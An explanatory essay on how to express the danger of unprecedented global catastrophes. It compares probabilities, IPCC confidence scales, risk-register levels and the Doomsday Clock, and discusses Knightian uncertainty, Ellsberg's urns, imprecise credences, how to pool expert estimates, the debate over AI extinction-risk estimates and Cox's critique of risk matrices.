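# Levels, Colors and Clocks versus Probabilities for Unprecedented Catastrophes

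## What levels, colors, clocks and probabilities each say

A global catastrophe is an event that would kill people or wreck societies worldwide, such as a large nuclear war, a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 or, on some accounts, the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence. Some scientists, governments and companies warn about such events by giving a probability. Others use a rank from 1 to 5, a color, a word such as "unlikely", or a picture, most famously the Doomsday Clock. Most of these events have never happened in the form people fear, so nobody can calculate their probability from past cases, as insurers do for house fires.

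The choice of format matters more for unprecedented catastrophes than for ordinary risks. A precise number can suggest knowledge that nobody has, and a color can be too vague to ever prove wrong. A format counts as honest here if the people who use it claim exactly as much as their evidence supports.

Nuclear war is a useful case for comparison because different bodies have expressed its danger in several of these formats. Comparing the formats is difficult partly because the events these bodies describe do not match exactly.

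### A single number

A *point probability* is a single number for the chance of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute (2024) and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate geopolitical forecasts, how likely a nuclear catastrophe is by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. The specialists' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. An interactive presentation of the study, with the same title, gives the general public's figure as 10%.

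Someone who answers 5% is making a quite precise claim that the fair odds against a catastrophe before the deadline are 19 to 1. The death toll and the date matter as much as the percentage because they let people in 2045 agree on whether the catastrophe happened.

A probability doesn't show how solid its basis is. The chance of rolling a 1 on a fair twenty-sided die is also 5%, and everybody who understands dice will give that answer, whereas the nuclear 5% is the median of 110 people's judgments. The median also leaves out the spread. Almost half of the specialists could have answered 0.1% and the rest 5% or more, or all of them could have answered within a percentage point of each other. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes a pilot study run partly to measure that spread, on the reasoning that the amount of disagreement between skilled forecasters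 and subject specialists gives some sense of how uncertain the forecasts are.

No single event could prove the 5% forecast wrong, because someone who gives it expects peace but allows for war. The outcome can still favor one forecast over another. A catastrophe by 2045 is five times as probable if the specialists are right as it is if the superforecasters are right, so it would be fairly strong evidence for the specialists. Peace until 2045 has a probability of 95% if the specialists are right and 99% if the superforecasters are right, a ratio of about 1.04, so it would be almost no evidence about who judged better. The usual test of forecasters is *calibration*, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in twenty of the events a forecaster calls 5% likely should occur. Checking that takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and this question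 will have one outcome, two decades after the survey.

The article summarized in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* presents forecasting as a complement to formal models, scenario analysis, wargames and surveys, all of which have limits.

### A range, and a rating of the evidence behind it

A *probability range* is a lower and an upper bound on a chance, such as 0.1% to 10%. *Confidence* is a judgment of how good the evidence behind a probability is. The best-known attempt to keep confidence separate from probability comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two scales.

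One scale consists of *verbal probabilities*, words such as "unlikely" that state a chance. In ordinary speech people use these words with no number attached. The IPCC gives each a range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

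The ranges nest inside each other, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and the boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Under the guidance, authors with enough information should give a range or a full distribution instead of these terms, and they may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. The scale is coarse at the bottom, where most estimates for catastrophes fall. "Very unlikely" would cover the superforecasters' 1%, the specialists' 5% and the public's 10%, a tenfold disagreement.

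The confidence scale has five steps, from "very low" to "very high", and no percentages. Authors choose a step by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Confidence rises with both, but there is no fixed formula, and two teams could rate the same combination differently. The guidance states that nobody should read these ratings as probabilities. For example, an author can have high confidence that an outcome is very unlikely. When agreement is low and evidence is limited, authors should give no confidence level and write "limited evidence, low agreement" instead.

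Suppose a writer took the two expert medians as bounds and reported "a 1% to 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, low confidence." (This is an illustration, not a published finding.) The writer would be claiming that the chance lies between 1% and 5%, and admitting that the grounds for saying so are weak. A reader would not know whether the range reflects a disagreement between two groups, each fairly sure of itself, or the doubts of one team, nor how surprised the writer would be if the true figure were 8%. The wider the range, the less any event could count against it, and a range from 0% to 100% can never be wrong. Neither war nor peace could refute the "low confidence" rating, but later research could show that authors rate confidence badly if their high-confidence findings kept failing.

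An IPCC team might well refuse to write that sentence, because a fivefold gap between two groups of skilled judges looks like low agreement. If the team also judged the evidence limited, then under the guidance it would report low agreement and limited evidence without giving a number.

The panel used the same scheme in its Sixth Assessment Report, where *Box 1.1, Figure 1* shows the steps from evidence to wording. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, describes the language as highly specialized. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the lines between its scales remain unclear. Part of the problem is that two passages in the guidance seem to conflict. One lets authors omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, which seems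 to let them give a probability with lower confidence as long as they state the level. The other says that confidence should be high or very high wherever authors assign a likelihood.

### A ranked level

An *ordinal scale* ranks levels from lowest to highest but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Numbered alert levels, letter grades and color codes are ordinal scales. A *risk matrix* combines two ordinal scales in a grid, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other.

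The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14 as the public version of a government security assessment, uses such a grid for 95 risks and scenarios, including "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". The UK Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, a web page for the 2023 edition, describes this as a state misreading another's intentions, wrongly believing that an attack is coming, and launching a nuclear strike. The grid in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) appears to put this risk at likelihood 3 and impact 4, which the guide labels "significant", one step below "catastrophic".

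Officials consider a risk rated 3 more likely than one rated 2, but the digits alone don't show how much more likely. The register's key defines level 1 as a chance below 0.2%, level 2 as 0.2–1%, level 3 as 1–5%, level 4 as 5–25% and level 5 as anything above 25%. Each step in the middle of the scale multiplies the chance by about five, so a 4 is roughly 25 times as likely as a 2, though the digits might suggest twice. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines the percentage as the chance that the "reasonable worst-case scenario" occurs at least once in the assessment period. That scenario is the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

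Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, but the grid does not mark which period applies to which risk. If the chance stayed constant and each period were independent of the last, a 1–5% chance every five years would come to about 4–19% over twenty years, while a 1–5% chance every two years would come to about 10–40%. Neither range is directly comparable with the survey's 5% by 2045, because a single mistaken strike might kill far fewer than 10 million people and the register's entry excludes wars that involve the UK or its allies. According to the guide, the government also keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public list.

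Because the levels have percentages, someone could check them as a group. Between 5% and 25% of all level 4 risks should occur within their periods. If none or most of them did over several editions, the officials would have misjudged. Nobody could run that test without the key that gives the percentages, because any frequency of events is consistent with "3 out of 5".

AI developers use ordinal scales too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses *AI Safety Levels* (ASL), ranked tiers that originally graded both models and safeguards but have graded only safeguards since October 2024. In AI policy, a *capability threshold* is a specified ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an AI system reaches it. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

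### A clock setting

The Doomsday Clock is a *symbolic indicator*, an image or metaphor of danger with no defined unit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists, created it in 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the hands once a year. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the board has 18 experts, who meet twice a year and consult a Board of Sponsors that includes Nobel laureates. Midnight originally stood for a nuclear exchange, but the Bulletin has since added climate change and "disruptive technologies". Rogers (2026), in *Doomsday Clock 2026*, describes midnight as the moment when people will have made Earth uninhabitable. On January 27, 2026, the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest setting so far.

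The clock's 85 seconds do not correspond to a probability or a date. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes delay that "increased the probability of catastrophe" but gives no probability. It covers nuclear arsenals, carbon dioxide, laboratory-made "mirror" bacteria and AI without indicating how much each contributed to the four-second move. It is also unclear what midnight would mean for some of these threats. Rachel Bronson, a former director of the Bulletin, has said that a clear before and after is much harder to define for climate change than for nuclear war.

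Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, called the Clock's number "frankly arbitrary" in a 2018 interview, The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?*. He said that what matters is whether the hands move forward or back. In UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, describes the Clock as both a metaphor for "the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action. If Krauss is right, the January move is only an ordinal claim, that the world became more dangerous during 2025. Critics can dispute that claim with evidence about treaties, warheads or emissions, but no later event would settle it, because both a quiet 2026 and a war are compatible with a dangerous 2025.

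Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists some that speakers switch between, including the hazard itself and the likelihood of an unfortunate event. The forecasters in the nuclear survey gave a likelihood, while the Bulletin's board does not commit to any one meaning.

### Three questions for any format

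The same three questions apply to all of these formats:

1. Does the warning claim what the evidence supports?
2. Does disagreement stay visible?
3. Can anyone later hold the authors to it?

Authors can be more precise than their evidence allows, by giving a decimal point they have no grounds for, or less precise, by giving a color when they could have given a range. The IPCC guidance recommends more precise statements as the evidence improves. If scientists understand a process poorly, they should describe only the state of the evidence. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they can add a confidence level. With better evidence they can give a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution if analysis or a formal survey of experts can support one. The less precise options are for something close to *deep uncertainty*, where experts do not know,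 or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine suggested that analysts develop scenarios for events whose likelihood or impact people know little or nothing about, and the National Academies repeat this advice in their discussion of nuclear risk.

Disagreement among experts can disappear before anyone chooses a format for reporting a risk. Groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an individual judgment before the discussion starts. They also ask teams to decide early where to report a range of views and where to report a collective one. The UK government asks panels of outside experts to challenge its risk assessments, but each risk still ends up as one number in one cell. Krauss described a similar process for the Clock, in which "a huge amount of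 discussion" led the group to converge on a number. The nuclear survey did better by reporting specialists and superforecasters separately. A single median for all 151 people would have hidden the gap between the two groups.

Authors can be held to a warning only if it specifies a deadline and an event that outsiders can recognize, and if some outcome would count against it. For very rare events, almost no outcome would, so people have to examine the reasoning instead. For this purpose, the IPCC asks for a "traceable account" that describes the evidence, agreement and assumptions behind each key finding. An outsider can find the weak step in such an account long before 2045, but not in a 5%, a 3 or "85 seconds" given without one.

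Staying within the evidence can conflict with being accountable for a forecast. Everyone has enough evidence to say "Nuclear war is possible", but no outcome could prove that statement wrong. Others can score "A 5% chance by 2045", but its author may have had grounds only for a range of 0.5% to 15%.

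## Can an event without precedent have a probability?

An author who defends a range of "0.5% to 15%" for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe assumes that evidence can support some numbers and rule out others. Two prominent twentieth-century economists doubted that it can when an event has no close parallels. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, answer that everyone who has to act inevitably has a probability for the event, even if they never write it down.

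### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. A gambler can calculate the odds of a fair die from first principles. An insurer can't do this for a house fire, but can count fires in similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few other cases resemble this one. Knight called the manufacturer's figure an "estimate" and thought it meaningless to speak of its true probability. He reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

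Knight did not draw a hard line between the two, though. Nothing in experience is absolutely unique, he wrote, so anyone who accepts a loose enough likeness can find comparable cases. An employer who can't find similar enough situations, he added, can instead check how often a manager's past judgments were right. Knight thought business depended heavily on this kind of assessment. Superforecasters' past records are likewise why people trust them on questions that nobody has asked before.

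Knight also noticed that a business owner makes an estimate and then judges how far to trust it, and that what the owner does depends as much on this trust as on the estimate. The IPCC makes the same distinction by using separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave examples closer to catastrophe. He saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. But he conceded that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that current prices already reflect what is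 coming, and that average opinion is probably better informed than their own. Keynes thought these conventions were flimsy and could collapse suddenly.

The European war began two years later. Because Keynes had made no forecast, the war did not prove him wrong, but his remark would also have been little help to a city council deciding in 1937 whether to build air-raid shelters.

### What a choice reveals

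The Bayesian answer goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, who proposed in 1926 to measure a belief by how far a person will act on it. Someone who will bet on a horse at 2 to 1, but at nothing worse, gives it a probability of one third. Suppose the council could build shelters for £1 million and expected them to prevent £50 million of losses if war came. On average, the shelters would pay for themselves if the chance of war was above 2%. Even if its members said they didn't know the chance of war, a council that voted no would be acting as though it was below 2%.

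This inference is loose. One vote gives only an upper limit on the council's probability, and the members might have voted no because the city was short of money. The American statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if all of a person's choices between gambles obey certain axioms, an observer can work out the person's probabilities from those choices. Under one of these axioms, the "Sure-thing Principle", if two gambles pay the same amount in some outcome, the size of that payment should make no difference to which gamble a person prefers.

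In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) disputed the idea that reasonable people always obey Savage's axioms. He asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls, all either red or black. Urn I has an unknown mixture, anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. Urn II has exactly 50 of each color. A player bets on a color and wins $100 if the ball drawn is that color.

Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which color they bet on within either urn. But they preferred betting on red from Urn II to red from Urn I, and on black from Urn II to black from Urn I. If these preferences revealed probabilities, the chances of red and black from Urn I would both have to be below 50%. That is impossible, since every ball is red or black.

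Another of his urns tests the Sure-thing Principle directly. It contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly choose I over II and IV over III. Choosing I over II suggests that they think black is less likely than red, so its probability is below one third. Bets III and IV are I and II with $100 added to each for yellow. The addition should not change their preference, but people now prefer the bet that pays on black.

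Ellsberg collected answers informally, not in a controlled experiment, and reported that several distinguished economists did obey the axioms. But many of the people who broke them, including Savage, still wanted to keep their choices after thinking it over. Ellsberg argued that people care about the "ambiguity" of their information (its amount, type, reliability and unanimity) as well as the probabilities. When he let people see a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red, they disliked that urn a little less but still avoided it. He expected ambiguity to be high wherever evidence is scanty or experts disagree widely, as is the case for most estimates of global catastrophe.

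A Bayesian can reply that people who prefer the known urn are making a mistake. Someone who can choose which color to bet on in the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide, which makes the chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains, the same as with the known urn. It is then hard to see why anyone should pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg mentions this trick in connection with Howard Raiffa's experiments on students. But governments facing a possible catastrophe can't toss a coin to decide whether to be exposed to war or to peace, so their ignorance about the odds doesn't cancel out.

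### Should a belief be a single number?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, which is sharp if it is one number and imprecise if it is a range. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives an example that makes ranges look attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Neither 18% nor 91% seems right, and more computing power would not settle the answer. Elga also mentions an example from earlier literature, the question of how likely a nuclear attack on an American city is this century.

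Some philosophers think a range is the right answer to such questions. Elga disagrees, but he quotes their case. Isaac Levi wrote in 1985 that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. James Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, a person's beliefs are like a committee. Each member has a complete and consistent set of probabilities, and the committee includes everyone whose numbers the evidence doesn't rule out. For a coin that has landed heads 83% of the time in thousands of tosses, all the members are close to 83%. For the stranger's bag, they range from perhaps 10% to 80%. Ranges also distinguish Ellsberg's two urns, whereas a sharp credence in red would be 50% for both.

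Elga's objection is about what a person with a range should do. He imagines someone who cares only about money and is about to receive two offers, one straight after the other, on some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 profit. Anyone with a sharp credence will take at least one, because A is attractive whenever the chance of H is below 60% and B whenever it is above 40%. If the person's credence is instead the range from 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth $12.50 on average at 10% and minus $5 at 80%, while Bet B goes from minus $7.50 to $10. The range doesn't determine whether to take either bet, so it seems that the person may turn down A and then B. Elga considers it irrational to give up a certain $5 in this way.

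Elga rejects each possible repair. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But if the evidence is too vague for a credence of 45%, it is also too vague to fix the price of a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Another repair is to let a choice narrow the range, so that someone who refuses bet A then thinks H likely enough to accept bet B. Elga's counterexample is a person who can't decide between a rain poncho and a suede jacket. Under this repair, putting on the poncho would make the person more confident of rain, although a choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

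That leaves repairs in which earlier choices bind later ones, for instance through a plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga compares someone who is offered B after refusing A with someone who is offered only B. Both face the same possible gains and losses and have the same beliefs about rain, so he thinks rationality must allow them the same options.

The disagreement is about that last step. Levi accepted the consequence Elga finds absurd, and saw no obligation to use the same probabilities in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. That seems right for anyone who thinks a person's past choices can be a reason for or against the next one. A person who knows both bets are coming can see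 that taking both beats taking neither, but it is an open question whether they must still act on that when B arrives. Elga admits that he has no further argument for those who don't share his intuition about refusing both.

Critics can also object that ranges lead to paralysis. If a protective measure is worth its cost only when the chance of disaster is above 3%, someone whose range is 0.1% to 10% gets no answer. Levi's solution was to count an option as acceptable if it is the best one under at least one probability in the range, and then let a person's value judgments narrow the choice further. In public policy this seems like a fair division of labor, with experts reporting what the evidence leaves open and elected officials deciding how cautious to be.

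It is harder to hold forecasters accountable for ranges than for single numbers. The usual scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they really believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) relies on a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, such as ranges, so a forecaster who believes a range may score better by reporting something else. People can still check many ranges as a group, as with the levels in the UK's risk register, but this is cruder than scoring single numbers.

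Elga's conclusion is also narrower than his title may suggest, because it concerns only the beliefs of perfectly rational individuals. He allows that two of them might hold different sharp credences on the same evidence, so a panel of ten could publish a range of probabilities even though each member held a single one.

### Letting the stakes choose the range

Richard Bradley (not the Bradley who replied to Elga with Steele), Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have developed an approach that keeps ranges but adds a rule for choosing which one to use. People can be surer of a vague claim than of a precise one, so experts might put the chance of some disaster at 1–2% with low confidence, 0.5–5% with medium confidence and 0.1–10% with high confidence. When the stakes are higher, a decision maker should demand more confidence and therefore use a wider range.

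For example, suppose a small firm can spend $3,000 to prevent a $100,000 loss, and a government can spend $3 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss. Each measure pays for itself on average if the chance of disaster is above 3%. The firm has little at stake, so it uses a range of 1–2% and declines. The government has more at stake and uses 0.1–10%, so its expected loss without the measure is between $100 million and $10 billion. A cautious government that judges each option by its worst expected result would spend the $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. Someone with a single credence of 1.5% who valued every dollar equally would decline both measures.

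Part of this idea appears in a 1982 theory by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. As Elga describes it, each probability distribution is rated for reliability. People ignore the unreliable distributions and choose the option whose worst expected result under the remaining ones is best. Elga points out that people following this rule can refuse both of his bets. Someone whose range depends on the stakes can also refuse both, but only if the range for those stakes extends from below 40% to above 60%. For a $10 bet, the range might well be narrower.

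The approach needs both the experts' ranges and a rule linking stakes to confidence. Evidence about the disaster can't determine that rule, because it is a judgment about caution, and two governments could reasonably choose different ones. The approach is least helpful for human extinction, where the stakes are as high as they can be, so decision makers would always use the widest range. Cautious ones would act on its upper end. If the protective measure had dangers of its own, decision makers would need an equally wide range for those, and the worst cases on each side might be about the same.

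### One number from two experts

Even people who want a single probability need a source for it, and experts often disagree. One expert might put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.1% while another, equally good as far as anyone knows, puts it at 10%.

The arithmetic mean of the two experts' probabilities, 0.1% and 10%, is 5.05%. Their odds are 1 to 999, or about 0.001, and 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The geometric mean of these odds, the square root of their product, is about 0.0105, which corresponds to a probability of 1.04%. The same two estimates therefore give pooled probabilities that differ by a factor of almost five. If a protective measure is worth buying only when the probability is above 3%, the choice of average determines whether to buy it.

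The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the two experts is right and each is equally likely to be. The geometric mean of the odds has the advantage of being more sensitive to the low estimate. If the expert with the lower estimate had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 5.05% to 5.0005%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall tenfold, to about 0.1%.

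The geometric mean of the odds handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Suppose both experts learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9.5% whether the experts update before or after their views are pooled. The arithmetic mean gives about 27% if they update first and about 35% if their views are pooled first. Using odds also avoids an inconsistency in the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 1% for catastrophe but 94.8% for no catastrophe, implying a 5.2% chance of catastrophe.

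Neither method is clearly more honest than the other. An author who publishes "5%" or "1%" should also publish the two estimates and the rule behind that figure, because readers might have chosen a different rule.

The problem also arises within a single forecast when the forecaster is unsure of its inputs. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on forecasting AI, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities covers several orders of magnitude. He preferred to show the result as a diagram, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

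### The case against probabilities of AI extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most direct case against using such numbers in government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that existing estimates of AI extinction risk have no basis that could justify them to a skeptic. They look for that basis in much the same places as Knight. They do not claim that a unique event can't have a probability.

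They argue that past cases don't help. People have compared human extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these is informative about whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

An event can be without precedent in human history and still have a well-grounded probability, because theory can sometimes replace past cases. No society on record has suffered a globally catastrophic asteroid impact, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests and physics help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are about technology and governance.

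That leaves personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the high end of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'. Where there were no past cases to count, Knight looked at the judge's record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that this fails too. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and a record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates very small probabilities.

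Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters. One gives the true probability of every event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and around a trillion on the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

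The calculation is a good warning about general track records, but their phrase "empirically undetectable" goes too far. The huge numbers come from spreading the questions evenly. Suppose instead that someone tested both forecasters on a thousand independent questions, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. The forecaster who said 1% every time would expect ten events. Most likely there would be none, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 23,000. However, these questions would probably have little in common with AI extinction.

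They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean upward. Forecasters in future tournaments may also start from the published medians and adjust a little. Estimates would then converge without new evidence, much like the conventions Keynes described.

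Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for caution, though, is political. They argue that a government, unlike a bookmaker, owes people an explanation when it restricts the release of AI models, and that "experts say 5%" isn't one. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her 15% estimate of AI doom as a sign of optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer plain statements in words, and they credit the Center for AI Safety's short *Statement on AI Risk* for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it.

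Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Bayesians that unique events can have probabilities. They deny only that these particular numbers justify public policy. Some replies miss this argument. The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024), for example, accuses their essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

A better reply came from a reader who commented on the essay, asking whether the uncertainty doesn't also apply to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about probability, and it has no more past cases behind it than the claims they criticize. They also begin by noting that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Those have no past cases either, so anyone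 who ranks AI above aliens is already judging at least which is more likely. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a respectable political principle about who must justify a policy, but it doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is.

Another reader argued that AI risk is harder to estimate than asteroid risk because forecasters can't leave out what people will do. Forecasters can ignore attempts to deflect an asteroid, but people build AI, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters who say 1% and 10% may therefore be assuming different amounts of safety work. Unless they state their assumptions, nobody can tell how much of the gap is real disagreement.

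Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to planning with a range. They want policies that make sense across many possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who asked about uncertainty added that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. To check that, officials would need to know whether "high" means 1% or 20%.

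## What is lost when a risk is sorted into levels

People who sort risks into levels don't have to defend an exact number, but they give up most of the arithmetic that numbers allow. They can also rank a small risk above a much larger one.

### What people can do with a rank

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurements by the calculations that make sense for them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies this classification to risk ratings. Weight and probability are on a ratio scale, so 10% is twice 5%. Celsius temperature is on an interval scale, so the gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On an ordinal scale, such as the finishing places in a race, only the order means anything.

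A simple way to test a claim about risk levels is to change the numbers that label them. Any five increasing numbers rank five levels equally well, and Krisper lists several sets in use, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If the claim is true with one set and false with another, its truth depends on the choice of numbers. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* makes the general point that science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

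Relabeling risk levels can reverse a comparison of their averages, even if the new labels keep the levels in the same order. Suppose one country faces a level 1 risk and a level 5 risk, and another faces a level 3 and a level 4. With the labels 1 to 5, the averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second country looks worse off. With the doubling labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the averages are 8.5 and 6, so the first country looks worse off. Comparisons of likelihood times severity can reverse too. Likelihood 1 times severity 5 is less than likelihood 2 times severity 3 with the labels 1 to 5 (5 against 6), but more with the doubling labels (16 against 8).

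Krisper points out that hardly anyone would try to multiply "high risk" by "low severity", yet the same operation seems plausible once digits replace the words. (Some reports on AI risk do multiply the words.)

Sorting risks into levels also makes them hard to add together. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, quote a warning in an international standard that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. This matters for global catastrophe because a government may care more about the total danger than about any single risk on its list. The UK register's key gives percentages for its levels, so a reader can at least work out a range. Ten independent risks at level 2, each with a chance of 0.2–1%, give a chance of about 2–10% that at least one happens, which would be level 3 or level 4.

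A published key can therefore make levels more than ordinal. If each step in likelihood multiplies the chance by ten, and each step in severity multiplies the deaths by ten, the levels are rounded logarithms, and adding the two levels roughly multiplies chance by deaths. But the rounding is so coarse that two risks in the same cell of such a grid could differ almost a hundredfold in expected deaths.

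Levels also hide how unsure the experts were. An expert whose range is 0.1% to 10% could justify any of the four lowest levels in the UK register but has to pick one. That expert could choose level 3, the same level as someone with excellent evidence that the chance is exactly 3%.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

The best-known criticism of risk matrices comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He compared the colors on a matrix with a numerical measure of risk, probability times severity. The project-management blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through his argument, in which probability and severity both run from 0 to 1. He set three conditions:

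- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** nobody can go from green straight to red by raising the probability and severity slightly.
- **Consistent coloring:** cells that contain risks of about the same size have the same color, at least for red and green. Yellow is for cells in between.

These requirements rule out most colorings. A 90% chance of severity 0.1 and a 10% chance of severity 0.9 are equally large risks, and all risks of that size lie on a curve that slopes downward across the grid. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would cross both cells. Some green points would then lie above the curve and some red points below it, which violates weak consistency.

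The bottom row can't contain a red cell either. It extends down to a probability of zero, so every cell in it includes risks smaller than some in the green corner.

Cox concluded that the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and that no cell in the next column or row can be red. His conditions allow only one coloring of a 3×3 grid with three colors, which has five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. They also allow only one coloring of a 4×4 grid.

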